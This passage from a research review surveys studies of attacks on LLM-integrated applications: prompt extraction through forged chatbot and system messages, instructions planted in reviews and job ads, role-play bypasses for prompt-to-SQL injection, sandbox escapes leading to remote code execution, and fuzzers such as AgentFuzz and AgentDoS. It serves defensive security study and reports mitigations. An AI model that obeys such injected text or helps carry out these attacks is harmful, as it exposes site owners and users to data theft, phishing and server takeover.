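Kaya and colleagues tried the attack on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most common plugin. Simply asking for the hidden instructions worked on 1% of sites, compared with 55% for a forged chatbot reply and 56% for a forged system message. In total, they extracted instructions from 219 sites (73%). They judged the replies by hand and counted a leak only if at least three sentences read like instructions to a chatbot. They did not have the original instructions to check the replies against.

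To test more harmful attacks, the researchers built their own copy of a chatbot for a shop selling water bottles. They tested 11 commercial models, with ten trials in each setting. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accepted extra system messages. "Strict" instructions told the chatbot not to do anything outside its role.

| Attacker's goal | Owner's instructions | Visitor's own message | Forged chatbot reply | Forged system message |
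|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the instructions | Basic | 12% | 34% | 54% |
| Reveal the instructions | Strict | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Write an unrelated program | Basic | 0% | 52% | 98% |
| Write an unrelated program | Strict | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Post a link in a staff chat channel | Basic | 2% | 4% | 30% |
| Post a link in a staff chat channel | Strict | 0% | 34% | 40% |

An attacker could use the posted link to phish the company's staff. Strict instructions did not prevent the link from being posted, probably because they did not cover how to use the messaging tool. When the researchers added specific rules to the tool's own instructions, attack success rates in their tests fell by 40% to 75%.

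All three of Google's Gemini models posted the link in every trial even without forgery, when the visitor simply typed the attack. But few websites had given their chatbots tools that an attacker could misuse. In April 2025, the researchers found 144 chatbots with active tools among the roughly 7,600 sites using the most common plugin.

#### Customer reviews in the prompt

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can copy text from a website's pages for the chatbot to use in its answers. They do not separate the site owner's text from reviews and comments, so an attacker could carry out an indirect prompt injection by posting a review.

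Almost every site in the sample used one of these 15 plugins, but a site is exposed only if the owner turns the feature on and visitors can post. To find out how often this happens, Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most common plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews. The researchers asked the chatbots about particular complaints, and 13 gave details from a review.

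With only 100 shops, the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 21%. It could also be higher, because some chatbots refused to discuss customers and the researchers asked each one at most five questions. The researchers posted no malicious reviews, so the 13% is the share of shops whose chatbots read outside text, not the share whose chatbots are susceptible to prompt injection.

In the test shop, a planted review contained an instruction for the chatbot to search for a competitor's products. With basic instructions, the attack succeeded in about 40% of trials when the software placed the review directly after the owner's instructions, but in only 13% when it labelled the review as output from a tool. Seven of the real plugins give page text the same high priority as the owner's instructions.

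Two of the WordPress plugins already had more than ten CVEs each for ordinary web flaws such as SQL injection, yet the problem with forged conversations went unnoticed for nearly two years. CVE counts would have given a misleading picture of these chatbots' weaknesses.

### Why thousands of applications are not independent

The three GPT Store studies report very similar rates of leaked instructions, but their results are not independent, because custom GPTs all run on OpenAI's models behind OpenAI's defences and their instructions start with the same text. A prompt that extracts the instructions from one will probably work on most others, and OpenAI could change the leak rate for all of them at once.

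In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues told the website plugin vendors about the forged conversations. By December the vendor of the most common plugin had moved the conversation history to its own server, which removed the exposure on about 4,000 of the roughly 8,000 affected sites. The vendor of the second most common plugin said some customers needed to be able to modify messages, and it added only a warning in its logs.

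Even the instructions that site owners write are often based on shared templates. Among those extracted from the 219 sites, 76% closely followed a known template and 31% were exact copies. The vendor later replaced its templates with stricter ones that forbid the chatbot from writing code. In the test shop, a similar ban cut the success rate of forged system messages used to request a program from 62% to 24% on OpenAI's models.

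Statisticians can estimate how much this kind of similarity reduces the value of a large sample. Suppose researchers test *n* applications in total, with *m* on each platform, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two applications on the same platform. For estimating a rate across platforms in general, the sample is worth about as much as this number of independent applications:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

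Yang and colleagues published figures for 200 applications on each of six platforms, and the rates varied between platforms more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from these figures gives an intraclass correlation (ρ) of about 0.02, which means the 1,200 applications carry about as much information as 250 independent ones. The margin of error around the overall rate of 89% therefore grows from about 2 percentage points to about 4.

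With the same value of ρ, 10,000 GPTs on one platform provide only as much information as about 50 independent applications. The estimate is crude because six platforms are too few to measure ρ well and the researchers did not choose them at random. It also ignores later changes to a platform. But it suggests that testing more GPTs from the same store would reveal little about applications elsewhere.

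Large samples are still useful for comparing GPTs within the store. Ogundoyin and colleagues found that both resistant and vulnerable GPTs identified their model as GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, and concluded that the model alone does not determine how secure a GPT is. These self-reports are weak evidence, and 11 of the 21 most resistant GPTs declined to answer. The conclusion is reasonable for differences between GPTs, but a model they all share could raise or lower the vulnerability rate across the whole store.

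### Do newer models still leak?

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a project called Nevan, which found that many models leak secrets from their system prompts. The project tested models rather than deployed applications. The researchers took 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, and fixed the list on 6 October 2026.

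The researchers gave each model a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code in any form. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to extract it. A model failed if the exact code appeared in any reply, so no person or model had to judge the result.

The agent obtained the code from 296 models (82%). Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio, and 50 never revealed the code. Simple requests were often enough. Asking the model to translate its instructions into French worked on 116 models, and asking for them in simpler English worked on another 67. These counts do not show which request is more effective, because the agent stopped testing each model once it revealed the code.

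The newest models from the large American companies mostly kept the code secret, while several recent Chinese models did not.

| Company | Kept the code secret | Revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
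| xAI | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | Grok 4.5 |
| Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai | – | Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 |

Late in the project, the agent held about 2,700 more conversations, mostly with models that had not yet leaked a code, and obtained only one more code. Newer models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5.1 revealed the code and the original GPT-5 did not.

Serpa and colleagues caution that a model that kept the code secret might still reveal it under a method they didn't try. Their rule also didn't count partial or encoded leaks, so Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-pro is classed as resistant even though it revealed information that could help an attacker reconstruct the code.

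The 82% figure gives every model equal weight regardless of how many people use it, and it counts several versions of some models, including four of GPT-4o, so it is not an estimate for applications. Many of the models are older, though developers may still be using them.

An application can also be more or less secure than its model. Software that checks replies could block the secret code before a user sees it, while a plugin that accepts forged system messages gives an attacker an advantage the Nevan agent never had. The test also gave each model strict orders to protect one short code, whereas about half of the leaked prompts that Yang and colleagues collected contained no instruction to keep them private. A model that passed the Nevan test might still reveal ordinary instructions that nobody had told it to protect.

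## Exploitation tests for code execution and SQL injection

Leaked instructions rarely give an attacker control of a server or a database, but two groups have tested real applications for attacks that do. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) looked mainly for remote code execution. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) looked for SQL injection, extending the group's 2023 work on the job-advertisement chatbot. Tong Liu, who led the code execution study, is not the Liu who led the HouYi study.

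### Searching frameworks backwards

Some applications answer questions by having the model write a short program. A user might upload a spreadsheet and ask for the average sale. The model writes Python code to calculate it, a framework such as LangChain runs the code, and the user sees the result.

Liu's group built LLMSmith, a tool that looks for this design in frameworks, the shared libraries developers use to build applications. They ran it on 11 open-source Python frameworks, including LangChain, LlamaIndex and PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data.

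LLMSmith searches backwards from a sink, such as Python's "exec" function, which runs text as program code. It finds the files that mention the sink and identifies the functions in them that call it. It then finds the functions that call those, and so on, until it reaches a public function that application developers use directly and that accepts a user's input. One such sequence, or call chain, in LangChain starts at a function for asking questions about spreadsheet files and ends at "exec".

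LLMSmith saves time by working backwards from sinks, so it examines only files that could lead to one. PyCG, a general tool that maps a whole program, ran for over 24 hours on LangChain's 1,600 files without producing a result. LLMSmith took under five seconds on LangChain and under a minute on all 11 frameworks. It extracted 51 call chains, compared with PyCG's 13.

A call chain is weaker evidence than a taint path because it shows that one function can lead to another, but not that an attacker's text travels the whole way. LLMSmith does not track the data automatically, so Liu's group checked all 51 chains by hand and could run arbitrary code through 44 of them. One of the other seven was a tracing mistake. The remaining six were real chains, but either an attacker could not control the text that reached the sink or the framework had isolated the code from the server. Later tools such as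 TaintP2X, which *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites, searched for taint paths in applications themselves.

It is harder to say how many chains LLMSmith missed. The researchers report a 25% miss rate, but it is based on only eight indirect function calls that they already knew about, of which the tool handled six.

### Twenty vulnerabilities, 13 CVEs

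The researchers counted 20 vulnerabilities. Auto-GPT, which runs code in an isolated container, was the only framework without one. Nineteen of the 20 allowed remote code execution, and the other let an attacker read and write files. An attacker could trigger 17 of them by typing a prompt. The other three needed a malicious file or a direct request to the framework's API, so a prompt injection test would not have found them.

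Developers confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities that LLMSmith found. The findings received 13 CVEs, six of them with a severity score of 9.8, and $1,350 in bounties. There are fewer CVEs than vulnerabilities partly because three LangChain functions share one CVE, as do two vulnerabilities in the small library Pandas-llm. Someone else had already reported one of the 20, and three had no CVE when the paper came out. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit LLMSmith with 11 CVEs, the figure its researchers gave in an earlier talk.

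Some frameworks had defences that failed. PandasAI ran code in a custom sandbox that blocked certain words and functions. A sandbox escape alone failed because PandasAI's long built-in instructions distracted the model from the attacker's request, and overriding those instructions alone failed because the sandbox still blocked the code. An attack that combined the two succeeded. LlamaIndex fixed its flaw after the first report, but the researchers bypassed the fix through another library that the code could still use.

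### How the 51 applications were found

A flaw in a framework matters only if applications expose it, so Liu's group next used two methods to look for applications on the public internet.

To find applications with public source code, the researchers searched GitHub for six of the vulnerable functions and found 453 repositories. Most repositories contain code that nobody has deployed, so they looked for web addresses in the project descriptions. They extracted 2,398 addresses, but only four in a random sample of 100 led to an application. After they filtered out links to images, social networks and other irrelevant pages, 157 addresses remained, 65 of them real applications. They then discarded applications that were broken, required an invitation or did not contain a vulnerable function, which left 24.

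To find applications without public source code, the researchers searched two online directories of AI products using keywords from the descriptions of the GitHub projects. They also searched social networks. This produced 136 applications, of which 27 remained after they removed those that were broken, charged a fee, required an invitation or had a complicated registration process. These exclusions probably removed many of the more established commercial products.

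The two samples therefore measure different things, and neither represents LLM-integrated applications in general. All 24 applications with source code used a function the researchers already knew to be dangerous, while the other 27 only had descriptions that resembled those of vulnerable projects.

### Does the application really run code?

LLMSmith tests each application in stages, and each stage rules out a different explanation for the result.

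1. **Does the application work?** The tester asks for something simple, such as a small sum.
2. **Does it compute or only guess?** The tester asks three questions that are very hard to answer without running code. The application must get at least two right.
3. **Does it run system commands?** The tester tries to run harmless commands on the server, such as listing files. If this fails, the tester tries to override the model's instructions or get round a sandbox.
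4. **Can it reach the network?** The tester tries to make the server contact a machine that the researchers control.

If the server can reach the network, a final stage checks whether it will download and run a script that gives the researchers remote control.

The second stage is necessary because a language model can invent program output, such as a list of files, that looks just like real output. One application appeared to display lines from a file on request, but its developer confirmed that it could not run code.

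One of the three questions asks for a SHA-256 hash, a 64-character code that a fixed calculation produces from any text. Changing one letter of the text changes the whole code, and nobody can predict the new code without doing the calculation. The researchers chose a random string, so the model was very unlikely to have seen its hash in training. A model that only guesses will produce 64 plausible characters, but the chance that they are correct is practically zero. The tester can calculate the correct hash and compare it with the model's answer.

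The other two questions, a decoding task and a long calculation, are less reliable because newer models may be able to answer both by reasoning through the steps. Two correct answers are enough to pass, so anyone repeating the test today should require a correct answer to the hash question.

A correct hash shows that code ran, but the code could have run in the user's browser, where it poses no threat to the server. The network stage gives stronger evidence because a connection arriving at the researchers' machine does not depend on anything the model writes.

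### Seventeen of 51

Twenty of the 51 applications passed the second stage. The researchers exploited 17 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection.

| Result | Source code available | No source code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications tested | 24 | 27 | 51 |
| Exploited | 14 (58.3%) | 3 (11.1%) | 17 (33.3%) |
| Remote code execution | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Full remote control of the server | 11 | 3 | 14 |
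| Full administrator rights | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Seven of the 16 code execution attacks needed no special technique because the application ran the code it was given. Another seven worked only after the researchers got the model to ignore its instructions, and two required bypassing a sandbox.

These successes are much more serious than those in the HouYi tests. Liu's group showed on a local copy of one application that an attacker with control of the server could change the answers other users received and record the access keys they entered. The attacker could also add a page that tricks users into downloading malware.

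With samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 76% for applications like those with source code, and from 4% to 28% for the others. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues attribute it to reading the code, which helps a tester find a flaw and design an attack. But how they chose the applications probably matters at least as much, and the reasons for the 34 failures support this.

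| Why the attack failed | Source code available | No source code | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Users could not type their own prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Code ran safely in the user's browser | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **10** | **24** | **34** |

A third of the applications without available source code could not run code, so reading their source would not have helped. They were in the sample because their descriptions resembled those of vulnerable projects.

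Only two of the 34 failures were clearly due to a deliberate defence. Both applications used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in a web browser, so an attacker could run code only on their own computer. This removes the threat to the server, but Pyodide supports fewer libraries and can be slow to load the first time.

The largest group of failures came from thirteen applications that malfunctioned during testing, even though the researchers had already tried to remove broken ones. These malfunctions provide no evidence about security, but counting the applications as "not exploitable" keeps them in the denominator and lowers the overall rate.

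The single SQL injection also says little about how common that flaw is, because the researchers chose applications that might run program code.

The results are also older than the paper's date suggests. Liu and Li had already reported the 33% figure (17 of 51 applications) in *LLM4Shell*, a 2024 talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, when the group had examined only eight frameworks. The group later tested more frameworks but did not run a new round of application tests, so the 33% describes applications that were online in early 2024 or before.

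Developers of eight frameworks replied to the reports within about two days, although fixes often took much longer. Some application developers added protection within two hours, but seven reports to application developers had received no answer by publication. LangChain, LlamaIndex and Streamlit, a service that hosts many small applications, have since warned developers about functions that run model-written code.

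### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Researchers had found SQL injection in commercial language products before chatbots became popular. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes tests on live products that turned questions into database commands. Baidu, one of the affected companies, rated every flaw the researchers reported to it as "Highly Dangerous".

Pedro and colleagues coined the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for attacks that make a language model write a harmful database command. They considered five frameworks and selected LangChain and LlamaIndex, because two of the others relied on these to write SQL and the third had few users. The two selected frameworks had very similar database components, and attacks designed for LangChain also worked on LlamaIndex.

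The researchers ran seven attacks on their own job-advertisement site, repeating each 20 times with GPT-3.5. In three of them, the model had LangChain's standard instructions, which did not limit the kind of command it could write. Users could delete a table, change someone's phone number or copy the whole list of users just by asking.

The researchers then added rules to the model's instructions, banning commands that change the database and requiring the model to return only the current user's data. Simply asking the model to ignore the first rule failed, but asking it to play a database assistant without restrictions worked every time. They bypassed the second rule by claiming to be another user.

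The last two attacks used text planted in a job advertisement. The first made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. It always worked on the version limited to one database command per question, but only 60% of the time on the version that could run several. The second replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset the victim's password and take over the account. It needed several commands, so it applied only to the version that could run them, where it worked every time.

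These rates measure how reliably a finished attack works, not how easily an attacker can find one. The researchers refined the wording of their prompts until the attacks succeeded, then reported seven examples. A later part of the study gives a better idea of the effort involved, because it includes failed attempts. Of 361 prompts written for it against the test site, only 75 (21%) achieved one of the four attacks on the restricted chatbot.

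Pedro and colleagues repeated the four harder attacks on seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and four open models including Llama 2. Two of the open models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run several commands in a row, and Tulu also failed one of the simpler tests. Every other attack changed the data or the answer as intended. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email attack changed the victim's address, but the model revealed this by mentioning the change or repeating it. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and required more elaborate prompts.

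### Five database applications

To test real software, Pedro and colleagues searched GitHub for three functions that generate SQL from ordinary language. The searches returned 1,107 repositories, possibly with some repeats. They chose five applications, most of them popular, and installed them on their own machines to avoid attacking live services.

They hired two security analysts, who first practised on the job-advertisement site and then had up to three hours each per application. The analysts tested every application with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, except Dataherald, which did not work well with GPT-3.5. The table shows their results.

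| Application | Change data by typing a prompt | Change an answer with planted text | Change data with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataherald | Blocked by its code | Yes | Blocked by its code |
| Streamlit SQL agent | Yes | Yes | GPT-4 only |
| Streamlit MRKL agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| qabot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Na2SQL | Yes | Yes | Not possible |

All five applications were vulnerable to at least one attack, and the analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack. These results may not hold for database chatbots in general, because the sample was tiny and two of the five applications came from the same repository.

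The exceptions were in Dataherald and Na2SQL, whose protections did not depend on the model recognising an attack. Dataherald's code rejected any command the model wrote that would change the database. Na2SQL ran only one command per question, so the model could not run another after reading the planted text.

The researchers also tested whether a model could produce the attacks. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the 361 prompts and reworded copies of them, and allowed it up to 40 attempts at each attack. It succeeded in 11 of the 23 combinations: nine of 11 with GPT-3.5 as the target model, but only two of 12 with GPT-4. The analysts succeeded in all 12 cases with GPT-4, so an automated scan of these applications would have made GPT-4 look much safer than it was against a person with three hours to spend.

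*Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up article for practitioners, therefore advises developers not to rely on a better model for protection. It acknowledges that public reports of attackers deleting a company's database this way are rare, and suggests this may be because companies do not disclose such attacks and the systems are still fairly new.

### Defences for database chatbots

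LangShield, the researchers' set of additions to LangChain, has four defences. The researchers also recommend tighter database permissions, but LangShield leaves them out because developers have to set them in the database itself.

| Defence | How it works | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Allows only commands that read data | Deleting or changing data |
| Query rewriting | Limits each command to records the user may see | Reading other users' data |
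| Preloading | Puts the user's own data in the prompt, so the model needs no query | Reading other users' data |
| Guard model | Uses a second model to look for planted instructions in database results | Both attacks with planted text |

Query rewriting is the least obvious defense. Suppose a user asks for everyone's email address and the model writes a query that fetches them all. Before running it, LangShield replaces the users table in the query with one that contains only that user's record. The query still runs, but it returns only that user's address.

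Checking and rewriting each add less than two milliseconds. Both follow fixed rules, so clever wording cannot change their decisions, although a mistake in the rules could still let an attack through. Preloading is practical only when the user's data is small enough to fit in the prompt.

The guard model is slower and less certain, but it was the only one of the four that stopped planted text from changing an answer. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless database results, though the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2% given the sample size. Most of the malicious texts were reworded copies of the analysts' attacks, and none were written to fool the guard, so an attacker who knew about it could probably get more past it.

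### Web flaws in a purpose-built application

SQL injection and code execution are two of the older flaws that an attacker can reach through a model. In August 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian described eight such flaws. They gave public examples for five and constructed the other three by analogy.

In one case, a shop's chatbot gave customers the contact details for any order number they entered, without checking whether the order was theirs. The order numbers were predictable, so an attacker could go through them and collect other customers' names and addresses without having to trick the model. This kind of missing access check is one of the most common faults in ordinary websites.

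Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to internal addresses that outsiders cannot reach. They built TicketOracle, a concert information site with a chatbot that fetches web addresses, and released its code. The same server hosts an administration page that accepts requests only from the server itself. They deliberately did not restrict which addresses the chatbot could fetch.

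In four of the attacks, the attacker types a request into the chat. The goals are to find out whether an internal service is running, read users' records, change data (for example, by deleting a user), and make a similar change when the server returns no visible reply. In the fifth attack, the attacker plants instructions in a concert review. The table shows successes out of ten trials for each model in April 2026. The last column shows the results when the chatbot's instructions listed the addresses it could fetch and told it to refuse all others.

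| Model | Find a service | Read records | Change data | Change data, no reply | Planted review | Planted review, with address rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
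| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same faulty application was fully exploitable with one model, but every attempt failed with two others. The address rules stopped all the typed attacks on every model, but they did not stop the planted review on Llama.

Llama's rise from six to ten successes does not necessarily mean that the rules made it less secure, because the researchers also altered the attack. They added a sentence to the planted review, which claimed that the rules had changed. Ten trials are also too few to rule out chance, especially as the researchers ran them one after another in the same conversation, where a model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. Claude's refusals, for example, became shorter and firmer as the researchers repeated the request.

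Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tried techniques like those in the prompt-to-SQL study on the newer models, without success. Their results suggest that simple wording from 2023 is now much less effective, but they did not try to improve the prompts, which is how Pedro and colleagues' analysts got past GPT-4.

Because the researchers added the flaw themselves, TicketOracle shows what can happen when a developer gives a model unrestricted access to internal addresses, but not how many developers do so.

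## Source code analysis and fuzzing of open-source applications

Researchers have to examine many applications to learn how often developers make mistakes like the one in TicketOracle. Doing this by hand takes too long, so they have automated it in two ways. Static analysis examines source code without running it, so it can cover thousands of projects. Fuzzing runs the application with many different inputs and checks for harmful effects. The tools described here all need source code, so the results cover open-source software and provide little evidence about closed commercial products.

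### Following model output through source code

Static taint analysis is an old technique for tracing untrusted data through source code. In an ordinary web application, the trace starts from user input. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the model's reply as the untrusted data and starts there.

Their tool, also called TaintP2X, first looks for every place where a program receives text from a model. The researchers listed 97 functions that return such text, 49 from model providers such as OpenAI and 48 from libraries such as LangChain. Developers often wrap these functions in their own, so the tool uses a language model (DeepSeek-V3) to identify the wrappers from the surrounding code and add them to the list.

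TaintP2X then searches for taint paths from these sources to 236 sinks, including functions that run code, query databases, open files or fetch web addresses. It searches forwards from the sources and backwards from the sinks, and checks where the two meet.

Finally, DeepSeek-V3 removes likely false alarms. It discards a path if the prompt is fixed text or if code along the path makes the model's reply safe. The tool assumes that users control anything passed into a function, but the text may come from another part of the program, so attackers may be unable to reach some of the paths it keeps.

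### Recall on known flaws

He and colleagues tested the tool on 35 known flaws. It found 27, a recall of 77%. With so few flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 88%. The tool found 18 of the 22 code injection flaws, all four flaws in reading or writing files, four of the seven SQL injections and one of the two server-side request forgeries. Its advantage over older tools came mostly from covering more types of flaw, since LLMSmith, one of those older tools, found 17 of the same 22 code injections.

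One of the eight flaws it missed was CVE-2024-23751, the flaw in LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL module. It did find the related CVE-2024-12911.

Three libraries (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vanna, which turns questions into database queries) account for 24 of the 35 flaws. Recall may differ for ordinary applications, whose code is less familiar and less tidy.

### A scan of 4,772 repositories

For the main scan, He and colleagues collected GitHub repositories whose code both connects to a model and contains a sink, then kept those with at least 50 stars. The table shows how many remained after each later step.

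| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Repositories with a model connection and a sink | 41,266 |
| Repositories with at least 50 stars | 4,772 |
| Possible taint paths before removing false alarms | 263 |
| Taint paths in the final result | 101 |
| Projects containing those paths | 75 |
| Issues submitted to developers | 40 |
| Vulnerabilities confirmed by developers | 7 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 5 |

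The 75 projects are 1.6% of the repositories scanned, which is the low end of the range that runs up to HouYi's 86%.

Most of the 4,772 repositories probably never pass a model's reply to anything dangerous. The sinks include Python's ordinary functions for opening files and fetching web pages, so the sample could include a program that reads a settings file and separately asks a model to summarise an article. Even before false alarms were removed, TaintP2X connected a model's reply to a sink in at most 263 repositories (5.5%). Of the final 101 paths, 74 led to functions that run code or commands, so the scan identified at most 74 repositories that might run a model's reply.

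#### How many of the paths are real?

The published figures don't show clearly how many of the reported paths are real. When the researchers tested each part of the tool on the same repositories, the complete version kept 114 of the 263 candidates, and 78 of those were real, a precision of 68%. Neither 114 nor 78 matches the headline result of 101 paths, all of which the paper's conclusion describes as valid. If the 68% precision applies to those 101 paths, about 69 are real.

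Only 36% of the original 263 candidates were real, so removing false alarms helped. But the number of real paths also fell from 95 to 78, so the model seems to have discarded 17 real ones, although the results table records only four such losses.

The remaining false alarms had three main causes. The tool mistook some ordinary functions for model calls, flagged some safe uses of sinks, and overlooked checks that take effect only at runtime.

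These errors do not explain the low overall rate. Correcting the count of 75 projects for false alarms and missed flaws gives about 1.4% of repositories. This figure is rough because it applies error rates for individual flaws to whole projects.

Developers confirmed only seven of the 40 submitted issues. The other 33 remain unconfirmed, which could mean that developers disagreed or never replied. The rest of the findings show that a real taint path is often not a serious vulnerability. The researchers did not submit them, mostly because an advisory or the documentation already covered the problem, the possible harm was small, or the code was only a test or demonstration.

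Two examples show how an application can remain vulnerable despite a defence. AnyNode, an add-on for the image program ComfyUI, has a model write Python code and runs it after checking it against a list of banned functions. The list was incomplete, and the researchers got the model to write code that created a file on the host computer. The coding tool gpt-engineer tried to keep a model's changes inside one folder, but it checked only how each file's path began, and a path can begin in the right folder and still lead outside it.

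People usually run both programs on their own computers, where whoever types the prompt already controls the machine. The flaws matter more if someone hosts either program for others, or if the prompt includes text from outside sources.

### How AgentFuzz tests a running agent

Fuzzing can confirm that harmful text reaches a sink when a taint path shows this is possible. A fuzzer runs a program on many variations of an input and records how the program responds to each. A directed fuzzer favours the inputs that get closest to a chosen place in the code, such as a sink.

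Traditional fuzzers change a few bytes at random, which would turn a prompt into nonsense. They also favour inputs that run new parts of the code. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriGrey* that code coverage is a poor guide for fuzzing agents, because an agent can run the same code while doing very different things, depending on which tool the model chooses.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built AgentFuzz to deal with these problems. (Fengyu Liu, the lead author, did not work on HouYi or LLMSmith.) Like LLMSmith, the tool first traces the functions that lead to each sink. It gives their names to GPT-4o, which writes a seed prompt, an ordinary request that should make the agent use those functions. If the names mention a calculator, for example, the prompt might be a request to work out a sum.

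AgentFuzz sends the seed prompt to the agent, records which functions run and gives the prompt a score:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

- *S* is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the ones leading to the sink.
- *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the shortest distance in the code from any function that ran to the sink.
- *P* is a penalty that grows each time the tool picks the same prompt or the same route, so that it doesn't get stuck.

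The two main parts have equal weights, but the distance *D* matters much less than the rating *S*. *D* cannot exceed 1 if the agent is at least one step from the sink, while *S* can reach 10. AgentFuzz also sets *D* to zero when it cannot calculate the distance, which happens often because many Python programs resolve function calls only at runtime. Without the rating, the tool found 27 flaws instead of 34.

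The tool next changes the prompt with the highest score. If the agent used the wrong function, GPT-4o rewrites the request, taking earlier attempts into account. If the agent used the right function but the input failed a condition in the code, a constraint solver works out what text would satisfy the condition. In one agent, for example, a search function ran text as code only if the text contained a particular label, so the prompt had to include that label.

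Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test command and checks whether the command reaches the sink too. The tool spends up to five minutes on each place where the code calls a sink.

### New flaws in 14 of 20 agents

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for agents, sorted the results by stars and chose 20 that had more than 1,000 stars and offered a web service. Thirteen of them had more than 10,000 stars. The researchers ran every agent with GPT-4o.

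AgentFuzz examined 828 places where the code called a sink and found 34 new vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 applications (70%). Thirteen were code injections, ten were server-side request forgeries, five were operating-system command injections, four were SQL injections, and two were template injections, in which software that fills in page templates treats an attacker's text as instructions. The paper lists 23 CVEs for these flaws, although one passage gives 27.

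The researchers checked every result by hand and found no false alarms. On the same 20 applications, LLMSmith found ten of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms.

Because a model might run a harmless test command but refuse a harmful one, the researchers replaced the test commands with real attacks, and all 34 flaws proved exploitable. Fourteen attacks needed extra wording to override the model's instructions or safety training, and five had to escape restrictions on what code could do. Seventeen, half the total, needed neither, because the attacker only had to ask for something the agent was built to do.

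Some developers had relied on the model for protection. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, instructed the model to reject requests with security risks, but the researchers bypassed this instruction.

The six applications without new flaws were Dify, Quivr, JARVIS, Chuanhu, PandasAI and Vanna. They are not necessarily safer than the others, because AgentFuzz counted only new flaws. Earlier versions of Quivr, PandasAI and Vanna already had CVEs, which He and colleagues included in their set of 35.

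### Using up memory and disk space

AgentFuzz looks for text that reaches a dangerous function, but an attacker can also disable an agent with requests that look harmless. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) built AgentDoS to find denial-of-service attacks that use up a server's memory or disk space until the agent stops responding. Several of them had also worked on AgentFuzz.

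One popular agent downloaded files for its users. It limited each download to 30 seconds and capped the number of messages in a conversation, but it never deleted the files. An attacker could fill the disk by starting one conversation after another.

AgentDoS has to determine when an agent releases the data it stores. It found 2,025 places in the 20 agents' code where stored data might build up.

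| When the agent releases the data | What an attacker would need | Share of the 2,025 places |
|---|---|---|
| After replying | One very demanding request | 77.3% |
| At the end of the conversation | Many messages in one conversation | 14.1% |
| Never | Many separate conversations | 8.6% |

Like AgentFuzz, the tool writes seed prompts and improves them, but it also scores each prompt by how much memory or disk space the prompt uses. A flaw counts only if the agent becomes unresponsive.

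Luo and colleagues chose 20 agents that offered a web service and had active developers in 2025. AgentDoS found 36 new flaws in 16 of them (80%), again with no false alarms. AgentFuzz found only three of these flaws, even after the researchers gave it the same list of places to test and the same way of recognising success.

All 15 CVEs from this study belong to three of the 16 affected projects: AutoGPT (seven), AgentScope (five) and SuperAGI (three). The other 13 projects have 20 flaws between them and no CVEs, so anyone relying on CVE records would miss them.

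How easily an attacker could exploit these flaws depends on the server. The researchers gave each agent the minimum resources its developers specified, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if the developers specified none. Some of the test files were about 30 GB each. A larger server would take longer to fill, and a company might set its own storage limits.

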